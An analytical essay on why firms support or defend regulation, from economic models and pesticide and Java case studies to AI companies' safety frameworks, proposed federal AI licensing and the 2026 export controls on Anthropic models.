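Suppose the early mover in the worked example spent $300,000 preparing for the rule, and its rival took three years to catch up. The early mover would earn an extra $450,000 in that time, more than recovering its investment. But after three years it would have no reason to defend the rule, because its stake is only the advantage it would lose if the rule were repealed, and by then it would have none left.

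The early mover's stake in the rule is worth about $298,000 when the company has three years of advantage left, assuming a discount rate of 10 per cent and a rule that would otherwise last indefinitely. The stake falls to about $45,000 with one year left and minus $100,000 with none. A company that expects its rivals to catch up soon may therefore already be losing interest in the law while its annual profits are still high.

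An advantage lasts longer if competitors can't copy it. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, gives the example of Unocal, an American oil company that developed cleaner gasoline. In 1991, Unocal presented some of its research to California's air regulator without disclosing that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The patent kept rivals from catching up, and the standard made it hard for them to avoid the patented fuel. Unocal's conduct also caused a scandal, and the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against the company in 2003.

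Trade secrets, newer equipment and a favourable location can also preserve a firm's advantage over rivals. A standard that becomes stricter each time rivals reach it can do the same, provided the firm can stay ahead. An official approval that takes years to earn may also have this effect.

A firm's advantage from regulation erodes when employees move to competitors, when suppliers sell the same compliance tools to everyone, or when a new technique makes compliance cheap. It also erodes when the government helps slower companies or when foreign companies that the law doesn't reach compete with the firm. Other advantages survive but stop depending on the law, for instance if customers start insisting on evaluated models for their own reasons.

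### Who lobbied for a costly climate bill

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The political scientist Amanda Kennard (2020) used the bill to test whether companies support rules that would raise their own costs but raise their competitors' costs more. After the vote, manufacturers' share prices did worse on average than expected given the wider market's performance, but in many industries a minority of companies did better than expected. This suggests that investors thought the bill would help some companies and hurt others.

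Kennard studied 8,216 listed companies in 276 industries, and counted a company as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate the costs a company's competitors would face, she measured how many were in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity, and how many were in places with coal reserves. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure raised a company's likelihood of lobbying in favour by about 70 per cent of the usual rate.

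The comparison accounted for the company's own location, market share and productivity, among other things. Companies with high-cost competitors may still have differed from others in ways the data missed, and Kennard calls the results purely correlational. Because the bill never became law, the study covers only the gains companies expected and can't show whether they would have defended the law once it was in force.

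The energy company Xcel comes closer to showing that. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a renewable energy requirement, which Xcel opposed. Xcel then found that the rule burdened its biggest competitors much more, because their gas plants were older and less efficient. It gained market share and had little trouble complying, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for an even stricter requirement. The law had changed what the company wanted, as policy feedback predicts. But Xcel hadn't planned its advantage, and one company's reversal proves little about other companies.

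Kennard also built a model of two companies that pay a politician for the level of regulation they prefer. The company with lower compliance costs lobbies for a stricter rule only if its rival's costs are more than twice its own, the same threshold as in the simple Cournot calculation. If their costs are closer, the rule hurts both companies and neither supports it.

Companies are less likely to support a rule when their foreign competitors are exempt from it. Suppose four companies share a market and the rule binds all of them. The leader gains if its three rivals' compliance costs average more than about 1.33 times its own. If two of the four are foreign and exempt, the leader gains only if the remaining domestic rival's costs are more than four times its own. An American AI law would therefore give domestic developers more reason to support it if it covered every company that sold models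 in the country, wherever it trained them. In Kennard's data, the link between rivals' costs and support looked weaker in industries with the most imports, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two other results bear on how long support might last. First, helping the slower company comply can reduce the amount of regulation, because it weakens the leader's reason to lobby. A government that paid for every developer's evaluations would make complying easier but might lose its most motivated ally. Second, as the politician loses interest in regulation, the supporter eventually stops spending on lobbying, while the opponent continues. Kennard finds this pattern in the years when George W. Bush's administration rejected the Kyoto climate treaty. Opponents lobbied hard, and there was no sign of significant pressure from supporters. An AI company might likewise stop lobbying for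 a safety regime when a hostile government takes office, which is when the regime needs its support. An established law might be more durable than the model suggests, because repealing it requires a vote in Congress.

### Pesticide makers that wanted stricter rules

In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had invented. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, attributes the lawsuit to patent expiry. When a pesticide's patent expires, other companies can sell cheap generic versions. If the inventor can get the old product banned, farmers have to buy something else, and the inventor may have a newer product still under patent.

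To test this explanation, Perlman examined American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and companies' petitions to change them. Princeton University's summary of the findings, *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after Perlman accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics. Companies also petitioned for tighter limits on their own less profitable products. An old pesticide can be more dangerous than a new one, so a company with a selfish motive may still be right about the danger.

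The companies also shaped the system that produced these decisions. Perlman (2023), in *How Precaution Begets Bias*, describes how innovative companies pushed for institutions that would re-examine products already on the market, while generic producers opposed those institutions. She attributes the later tightening of limits on older pesticides to the innovative companies' knowledge rather than their political power. Regulators depended on these companies for much of the scientific evidence, so a company could influence a decision by choosing what to submit and when.

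The same tactic seems to be rarer in medicine. Perlman looked at about 200 requests since 2000 for the drug regulator to decide whether a product had left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective. A company behaved as her theory predicts in only nine cases, and it got the ruling it wanted in three of those. Drug companies may hold back because they fear for their reputations. It is also easier to check whether a medicine harms its users than to trace the effects of a pesticide.

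Pesticide makers have a more durable reason to support regulation than the early mover in the worked example, because each new patent gives them another old product to remove from the market. An AI developer could similarly retire a model while competitors still offered free open-weight models of about the same ability, then submit evidence that models of that generation were too dangerous to sell. The evidence could be sound even if the developer's motive was to get rid of the competition. A regulator would need its own way to test older models, because the developer might report only the dangers it benefited from disclosing.

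### Investing to change the rule

This section has mostly treated the standard as fixed so far, but companies can also influence how strict it becomes. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool believed it could use regulation to its "competitive advantage". DuPont's support for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals is a more famous example.

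Puller models a regulated company's decision about investing in cheaper ways to comply. A regulator announces a standard, companies invest, and the regulator then revises the standard before they compete for customers. If a company makes compliance cheaper, it gives the regulator reason to tighten the standard, which would raise the company's own costs again. This "ratchet" effect discourages investment. But a stricter standard also raises rivals' costs, which encourages investment if the innovator can comply more cheaply than they can.

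In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist has no rivals whose costs it could raise, so it invests nothing unless the regulator can commit to a standard in advance. The standard achieves 83 per cent of the possible improvement in social welfare without that commitment and 98 per cent with it. With two competing companies, the figure is 99 per cent even without commitment, because each company knows that if it holds back, the other can innovate and leave it with higher costs.

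Copying weakens this incentive. When neither company can use the other's technology, each invests 0.08 in the model's units. Investment falls by half if 40 per cent of each company's progress benefits the other, and stops at 80 per cent. An AI regulator would want developers to share ways of detecting dangerous capabilities, but sharing more would reduce the advantage that might lead a developer to invest in those methods or defend the regime. A government could pay for that research itself, as Puller suggests for monopolies, but it would have to find supporters for the regime elsewhere.

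A large lead can also cause problems. In Puller's model, if one company's compliance costs are somewhat higher than the other's, the regulator relaxes the standard to preserve competition, and the leader has almost no reason to innovate further. If the gap is wider, the leader may innovate enough to bring about a standard that forces its rival out. If it is wider still, the regulator doesn't regulate at all. Puller warns that these results depend on the model's specific equations and numbers, so the exact thresholds don't transfer to a real industry.

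A technological leader may also have less reason to support tough policy if it is a tax rather than a uniform standard. When pollution becomes cheaper to prevent, a regulator that sets standards will tend to make them stricter, but one that taxes pollution can reduce the tax and still get cleaner air. Under a tax, an innovator therefore helps to lower its rivals' tax bills.

A company can also influence a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance would cost. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes two companies, one more efficient than the other, that can each choose a cheap, dirty technology or a clean, more expensive one. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is affordable, and initially believes it probably isn't. The more efficient company can't change this belief just by saying the cost is low, because it would gain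 from the rule either way and would make the same claim if it were false. Instead, it adopts the clean technology before it has to, which reduces its profit now but may persuade the government to impose the rule on its rival.

For this to work, the company must care enough about future profits to make the sacrifice worthwhile. But if it cares too much, it will sometimes adopt the clean technology even when the cost is high, and the government may impose a rule that does more harm than good. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, this can happen when profits after the government's decision count more than 1.65 times as much as profits before it.

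In Denicolò's other example, an established company can gain from a rule even if it is no better at complying than its competitors. It faces a possible newcomer, which must pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If the rule makes entry unprofitable, the established company keeps its monopoly. It is then better off with the rule as long as the rule raises its unit cost by less than a third of the highest price any customer would pay. The worked example has the same fixed-cost problem, but this version is more troubling because even a company with no special skill in safety could gain a large stake by keeping others out.

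Voluntary safety work can have other motives, however. A company may hope to attract customers, which works only if they can see what it is doing, or to persuade the government that no new rule is necessary. Denicolò points out that a company trying to prevent regulation would prefer the stricter rule never to pass, whereas a company trying to bring it about may welcome the rule and even lobby for it. In California, the oil company Arco supported costly new gasoline standards in the early 1990s although its industry association strongly opposed them. An AI developer that tests its models more thoroughly than the law requires could have either aim, and its lobbying on a bill that would make every competitor run the same tests is better evidence of which one it has than the tests alone.

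## Institutional entrepreneurship: actors who build new rules

In Puller's and Denicolò's models, companies try to influence a standard that a government already has in mind. But often someone other than the government thinks of the standard first. To sociologists, an institution is a rule or practice that people take for granted, even if no legislature enacted it. In 1988 the sociologist Paul DiMaggio argued that new institutions arise when "organized actors with sufficient resources" see them as a way to get something they value highly. Hardy and Maguire, in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Change in Fields*, trace the idea of the institutional entrepreneur mainly to that argument.

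DiMaggio's definition could cover almost any ambitious organisation. Battilana, Leca and Boxenbaum (2009) narrowed it by requiring the actor both to start a change that breaks with existing institutions and to take an active part in carrying it out (summarised in Welter and Smallbone 2015, *Creative Forces for Entrepreneurship*). The actor doesn't have to succeed, and the change may be a by-product of its other activities.

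Battilana and Casciaro note in *Change Agents, Networks, and Institutions* that letting nurses discharge patients transfers decisions from physicians to nurses. That transfer is what makes the change a break with existing practice. By the same standard, an AI company makes a break when it lets an outside body decide whether its safeguards are adequate, because the company no longer makes that decision itself. Publishing longer safety reports only extends what the company already does.

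### Campaigners, rule-breakers and lobbyists

The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar figure, the policy entrepreneur. Mintrom quotes his definition of one as someone willing to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money "in the hope of a future return". One person can play both roles, but a policy entrepreneur promotes a proposal and may be finished once a government adopts it, while an institutional entrepreneur has to help put the new practice into use, and may do so without any statute.

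Other companies challenge existing rules to make room for their business. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) studies businesses such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law was a significant part of the business plan. These companies operated in legal grey areas, tried to grow "too big to ban", and mobilised their users as a political force. They mostly needed legal obstacles removed, whereas the companies that wrote AI safety policies in 2023 added rules where few existed.

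Ordinary lobbying is more reactive. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, describes it as protecting a company's existing profits, usually at a small cost relative to the rest of its business. A developer that asks for a higher size threshold in someone else's bill is lobbying in this sense. It creates no new practice and can stop as soon as the legislature votes.

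### Why insiders would change the rules

Institutional entrepreneurship raises a puzzle that sociologists call embedded agency. If existing rules shape what people want and can imagine, how does anyone inside the system come to change them? Hardy and Maguire explain that the organisations powerful enough to force a change benefit from the existing rules, while organisations at the edge have more to gain from change but lack the power to make others follow.

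Powerful organisations can build new rules partly because they often belong to more than one field. Leading French chefs visited Japan and used what they learned there to develop nouvelle cuisine. Large Danish organisations took up American diversity management through employees and consultants who had worked abroad or in the feminist movement. Outsiders can succeed too. Rachel Carson, who worked outside the pesticide industry, helped change how people used pesticides.

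Smets and Reihlen, in *Institutional entrepreneurship*, observe that in a new field, where rules are still weak, actors can shape emerging standards to their own interests and secure a central position. Frontier AI was such a field in 2023. Its leading developers had money and expertise, and few established safety rules to overturn.

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty encourages people to build new institutions. Some expect people to build them to reduce uncertainty, but the sociologist Jens Beckert argued that a rational actor will break with existing rules mainly when the situation is fairly predictable, because it can only then estimate whether it will benefit from the change. A company that promises to stop work if its models become too dangerous cannot know, when it makes the promise, how much it will lose by keeping it.

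The concept also makes it tempting to write history as the work of heroes. Welter and Smallbone quote a critic who points out that Nelson Mandela could not have achieved much without the long struggle of the African National Congress. Weik (2011), in *Institutional Entrepreneurship and Agency*, sees the opposite danger in theories that credit groups or everyday work, since they may be too broad to describe anything in particular. A useful account has to identify who did what, and what would have been missing without them.

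### Sun, Java and the need for rivals

In 1995 Sun Microsystems released Java, software meant to let programmers write an application once and run it on any type of computer. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Sponsorship of Common Technological Standards* (Garud, Jain and Kumaraswamy, 2002) follows Sun's attempt to make Java a common standard, covering events up to April 2000. Sun owned the technology and hoped it would weaken Microsoft, whose Windows system dominated personal computers. To do that, Sun needed other companies, including its competitors, to build on Java.

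Sun won support for Java by giving up some control over it. Programmers could download it free, and companies that licensed it could modify it as long as they shared their changes. By the end of the year 38 companies had licences. Even Microsoft decided to take one, because its web browser couldn't run Java and was falling behind Netscape's.

Microsoft then added its own extensions to make Java work better with Windows. If every company did this, programs would no longer run everywhere, so Sun sued Microsoft and introduced more than 5,000 compatibility tests. A neutral organisation might have done the same, but Sun also sold products that competed with those of its licensees. Evidence in the lawsuit revealed that Sun had secretly granted waivers to favoured partners that had failed the tests, including IBM. One member of the Java group complained that Sun wanted to be both referee and player.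 In 1998 Hewlett-Packard announced a rival version of Java for electronic devices, and the next year it joined Microsoft and others in a group that aimed to set an alternative standard.

Sun also wanted a neutral body to approve Java. It applied to the International Organization for Standardization in 1997, but two years later the members voted that a company in Sun's position must hand over maintenance of the standard, and Sun withdrew. It then tried a European association of computer manufacturers and withdrew again. Egyedi (2001), in *Why Java Was – Not – Standardized Twice*, notes that proprietary standards seldom go through formal standardisation.

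Garud and colleagues call Sun's position a "legitimacy trap". A company that both writes and enforces a rule will look self-serving even when enforcement is necessary, because it could write the next version to suit itself. Java survived. More than 200 companies had licences by the end of 1998, and in 2000 Sun offered members of the Java group a larger role in extending the standard. But Sun lost allies and spent years on applications that failed.

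An AI company that promotes its own safety standard faces the same suspicion Sun did with Java, but has less to offer other companies. Java became more useful to each company as others adopted it. A safety promise puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals make it too, but their promises don't improve its product.

### From company policies to law

The path from company policies to AI law began with ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluator now called METR. In 2023 it proposed that developers state in advance which dangerous capabilities they would test for and what safeguards they would need before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy from a major developer that September and credited ARC Evals with the approach. The company based its graded safety levels on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and promised to pause training if its models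 became too capable for its safeguards.

The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, but no government could fine them for breaking any of these promises.

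Lawmakers then made part of the practice compulsory. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for a safety framework from the largest developers. In September California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The legislature noted in the law's findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. The companies' existing practice had given lawmakers something specific to require. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that practices the leading developers adopt are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

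Developers paid for their own policies, donors paid for ARC Evals, and taxpayers paid for the summits and legislation. Companies had less control over each successive text. Their own staff wrote the 2023 policies, and the companies agreed the Seoul promises with governments. Independent experts drafted the European code after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Legislators wrote the California law.

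The developers that already had frameworks gained a head start on complying, but this advantage is probably too small to explain years of political effort. A framework costs little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and rivals can read the published ones before writing their own. These developers may have gained more by avoiding a stricter law, since SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, the California bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier.

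Anthropic meets both of Battilana, Leca and Boxenbaum's conditions because it committed itself to a new practice and then carried it out. But it did not act alone. Without ARC Evals, the idea might have looked quite different, and without the British and Californian governments, it might have remained limited to a few companies.

Anthropic also avoided Sun's problem, because it didn't own the standard. Each company wrote its own framework and chose its own thresholds, so a rival could join without accepting Anthropic's judgement. The drawback was that two companies could both keep the Seoul promise while defining "intolerable" very differently.

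### Fathom, Dean Ball and AVERI

The campaign for independent verification started outside the large developers. The policy writer Dean Ball published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such verification. He proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misused their models. This plan breaks more sharply with existing institutions than a company safety policy does, because it would move part of the judgement about whether a developer took enough care from courts to private certifiers.

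Ball's design also deals with the problem Sun could not solve, because developers have a reason to join and none of them owns the rule. The certifiers would compete on cost and technical approach, as in any evaluation market. Because developers could decline to join, the scheme would also have to compete with the existing legal system. Ball adds that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so a third party that passed it between them would be useful in itself.

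Ball also held posts at the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation, and he writes that the views in the paper are his alone. He thanks three people from Fathom, Blake Pierson, Andrew Freedman and Bri Treece, as well as the people who gave him opportunities for "policy entrepreneurship". The acknowledgements name no donors. They show that Fathom supported Ball, but not that it commissioned the proposal. Fathom then backed SB 813, a California bill built on a similar exchange. The bill did not become law in 2025.

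Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026. Hardy and Maguire describe a study of Canadian HIV/AIDS advocacy in which the successful entrepreneurs had legitimacy with several groups and could bring them together. A former employee of a leading developer who now campaigns for outside audits may have a similar advantage.

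Fortune reported at AVERI's launch that it had raised $7.5 million from donors that included Fathom, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. The AI Underwriting Company could gain customers if audits became normal, because insurers need a way to measure the risk they take on. AVERI planned to promote audits rather than sell them, so it had less to gain financially than a commercial evaluator.

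Ball's plan would give developers legal protection and bring certifiers clients. The likely losers are people harmed by the misuse of a certified model. They could still sue the person who misused it, but that person may have no money. Neither Fathom nor AVERI trains frontier models, so neither would have to pass the tests it recommends. This protects them from the charge that they are trying to handicap a competitor. It also means they would not bear the main burden if the tests proved slow, expensive or useless.

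### Does a rule bind its builder?

In February 2026 Anthropic released a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

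A company that pauses loses ground mainly because its rivals continue. When Anthropic made its pledge in 2023, it could hope that others would follow, and at Seoul 15 other companies promised something similar. But none of them could be sure that the rest would keep the promise. By 2026 it was much easier to estimate what a company would lose by stopping alone, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise that it would do so.

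SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change. It requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them rewrite those frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law made the easier parts of the 2023 policies mandatory, such as writing down the tests and safeguards, and left the harder promise voluntary.

Even if developers could not rewrite their own rules, the penalties would restrain them only weakly. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month and expects a three-month pause to cost it a tenth of its revenue over that period, or $300 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find 300 violations before the fines matched the cost of pausing. The rest of the incentive would have to come from the developer's concern for its reputation, which it can partly protect by openly announcing and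 explaining a change to its rules.

The European code is somewhat stricter. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and the Commission can question that judgement. Still, each company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

The revision does not make the original policy a failure, because Anthropic's rivals now have a legal duty in California to publish frameworks, and they would still have it if Anthropic lost interest in the subject. By building the rule, Anthropic bound itself to that duty too. But it kept control of the clause that could have hurt it most, much as Sun refused to let a standards body maintain Java.

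A legislature could let developers tighten their frameworks freely but require an outside body's consent before they loosened them. Some developers would probably respond by promising less at the outset, so the law would also need a minimum standard. A developer that supported such a law would be giving up the freedom to loosen its framework on its own, as Anthropic did in February 2026. That is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a policy.

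## Licensing and approval before release

A developer can loosen its own safety framework when a rival gets ahead, but not the terms of a licence, because the government decides whether the product may be sold. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic needed the government's permission even though there was no licensing law.

### How a licence works

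The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, contains most of the usual approval steps. The Commerce Department would write the trigger, the rule that decides whether a model needs approval. To apply, the developer of a covered model would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and submit evidence about its training, safety tests and release plans.

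The NSA would then check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could take 30 more, so a decision would come by 30 April. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a decision, according to the news site MeriTalk.

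Licences often expire too, and a regulator can usually revoke them. The bill comes closest to renewal by requiring a new review whenever the developer substantially modifies the model. A separate bipartisan House proposal, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models already in use if it considers them too dangerous.

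A licence for a single model loses much of its value when a better model appears, perhaps within months, and the developer has to apply again. A licence for the whole company is worth far more, so the regulator has much more leverage when it threatens to revoke it.

### An order, a bill and a framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of AI models before release, without requiring a licence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which can be well before the public gets it.

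Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to drug approval, calling it an "FDA for AI". But the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it gives companies no legal rights against the government. A developer that cooperates for 30 days therefore has no enforceable promise that it can release its model afterwards. Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order builds "significant institutional architecture". A later Congress could make the same tests compulsory.

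The National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed in October, is at the other extreme. Her *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a federal charter, modelled partly on those of national banks, that every AI company would need in order to do business in the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that executives would certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury.

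| | Executive order of 2 June | American AI Security Act | National AI Charter Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Nothing; review is voluntary | Covered models, before release and after major changes | Every AI company, and high-risk systems before release |
| Who decides | The NSA decides which models count as covered | The NSA reviews each covered model | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for the rest |
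| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Charters need reapproval every 10 years |
| Status in late 2026 | Signed and in effect | Before two House committees | A framework, not an introduced bill |

Other members of Congress have proposed licensing as part of broader restrictions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval to deploy them. The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

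### Who gains from each design choice

Developers can easily plan around a fixed threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers safely below the threshold would want to keep it where it is, while those above it or about to cross it would have reason to oppose the law or ask for a higher threshold.

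A threshold based on risk exempts a large but harmless model, which removes its developer as a likely opponent. It also covers a small developer whose model is unusually good at hacking. Evaluators gain because somebody has to measure the risk. However, if the tests are classified, as they are under the June order, a developer may not know how to prepare for them. The order lets developers ask during development whether a model is covered, which helps a little. By contrast, a company could cross the charter proposal's $1 billion threshold after one successful funding round, without changing its models.

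How a licensing regime treats existing firms probably matters more. If companies already in the market get licences automatically while newcomers must work for theirs, the existing companies have a reason to defend the regime from the first day, and newcomers become its opponents. Exempting existing models gives companies much less reason to defend the regime, because those models will soon be out of date.

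Jayapal's framework would instead make existing giants give up parts of their business. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and a chartered company could not operate in search or social media. Google, which owns data centres, AI models and a search engine, would presumably have to break itself up. Independent model developers might like that, but the framework does not define "AI company", so even they would struggle to estimate their gains.

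Licence fees can fund a competent regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has an operating budget of $15 million. It needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI action plan, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. If five frontier developers split the $69 million gap equally, each would pay $13.8 million a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Fees based on revenue would draw less opposition from small companies. Whether fees are flat or based on revenue, an agency that depends on them loses income when it revokes a licence.

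Companies also care about how long a review lasts. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the draft order of May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14. If a new model would earn its developer an extra $5 million a day, a 90-day delay would cost $450 million and a 14-day delay $70 million. The cost would be lower if the developer could do other work on the release during the review. A long review also helps rivals whose models are already on sale, so they may favor one for reasons unrelated to safety.

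The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't answer in time. If silence means approval, as in the American AI Security Act, developers don't have to worry about an understaffed agency delaying them, but opponents of the regime can weaken it by cutting the agency's budget. If the NSA could complete 10 reviews in a period when developers submitted 25 models, the other 15 could go on sale unreviewed. If silence means refusal, the same cut would keep those 15 models off the market, and their developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers or for repeal, which might be cheaper.

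### Wanting the gate but not the standard

The best argument that licensing creates durable industry support is that a licence can be valuable even if it doesn't improve the holder's product. Suppose three licensed developers each make $1 billion a year in profit, and a fourth competitor would reduce that to $850 million each. Repealing the licensing requirement would let that competitor in and cost each holder $150 million a year. The holders would still have this reason to oppose repeal after they all became equally good at passing the test, whereas an advantage based on better compliance skills would be gone.

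But the licence holders have no similar reason to want better tests. Suppose each holder earns $1 billion a year, and a fourth company would reduce that to $850 million. If a tougher test would keep the fourth company out but cost each holder $200 million a year, they would earn only $800 million, so they would prefer the old test and the extra competitor. They would support the tougher test if it cost them less than $150 million each, or if it applied only to newcomers. A regulator could therefore find that the holders defend the licence for decades but resist nearly every attempt to raise the standard.

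Licence conditions can also create supporters outside the AI industry. If a regulator lets selected banks and software companies use a model first, they get a head start on their competitors. They may then defend this early access even if the accompanying safety review has become a formality.

The argument against relying on licence holders to defend a regime is that a regulator strong enough to keep competitors out can also stop the holders from operating. The charter framework is an extreme case. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes losing a charter as essentially a "corporate death penalty", and a company worth over $1 billion would need Congress to approve its right to operate. Such a company would have strong reason to seek support in Congress, but it might do so either to protect its own charter or to abolish charters altogether.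 A company with less to fear from its regulator is more likely to defend the regime.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing, an order cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

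The government did not publish its reasons for the export controls. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The government and the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious such a weakness was. One source told Axios that the export controls might have been unnecessary if they had agreed on one.

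The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico's reporting, says the government acted after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to sabotage the company. But Amazon also develops AI models, and a less friendly competitor could use the same route. A formal process would at least let the accused company see the evidence and answer it.

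By 26 June the government was allowing Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, while Fable 5 stayed blocked without explanation. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. By then OpenAI had begun its own restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

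*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal AI safety rules, calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The process had a decision, conditions and something close to revocation, but no published trigger or standard of evidence. The White House denied that it was licensing anything, and said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model widely. In August, ARI (2026) nonetheless wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

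### Does discretion create a demand for rules?

The industry's response in June was surprising because many of its leaders had funded Trump's campaign against regulation. Paul Lekas, who leads global public policy at an association representing leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". He described a coordinated industry push for a framework, through either an executive order or legislation. A senior AI executive complained anonymously of a "de facto European-style licensing regime".

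This could happen quickly because of how a stake is defined. Suppose a developer would make $1 billion a year in profit with no government review. If officials can stop its sales without warning, and each year there is a 50 per cent chance that it loses three months' profit, its expected profit falls to $875 million. A statutory review that costs it $40 million a year would leave it with $960 million. The developer would therefore gain $85 million a year if the statute replaced the officials' discretion, even if it had invested nothing in compliance beforehand.

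The developer has this stake in the statute only if officials might otherwise use their discretionary power. If a new president promised never to use it, the developer would earn $1 billion without the statute and would gain $40 million a year from repeal. The statute also has to limit that power. If officials could still issue surprise orders after a model passed its review, the developer would pay for both and expect to earn only $835 million, less than under discretion alone. A bill that added an NSA review but left the Commerce Department's export powers untouched could therefore lose the support that the events of June seemed to create. The court approval in Anthropic's draft bill would solve part of this problem.

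The timing is also a reason not to attribute too much industry support to the June restrictions. OpenAI had published *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* by 3 June, before the restrictions. Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's, calling for a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). So discretion did not create either company's interest in federal rules, though it may have created more interest among companies that had previously hoped there would be no such rules.

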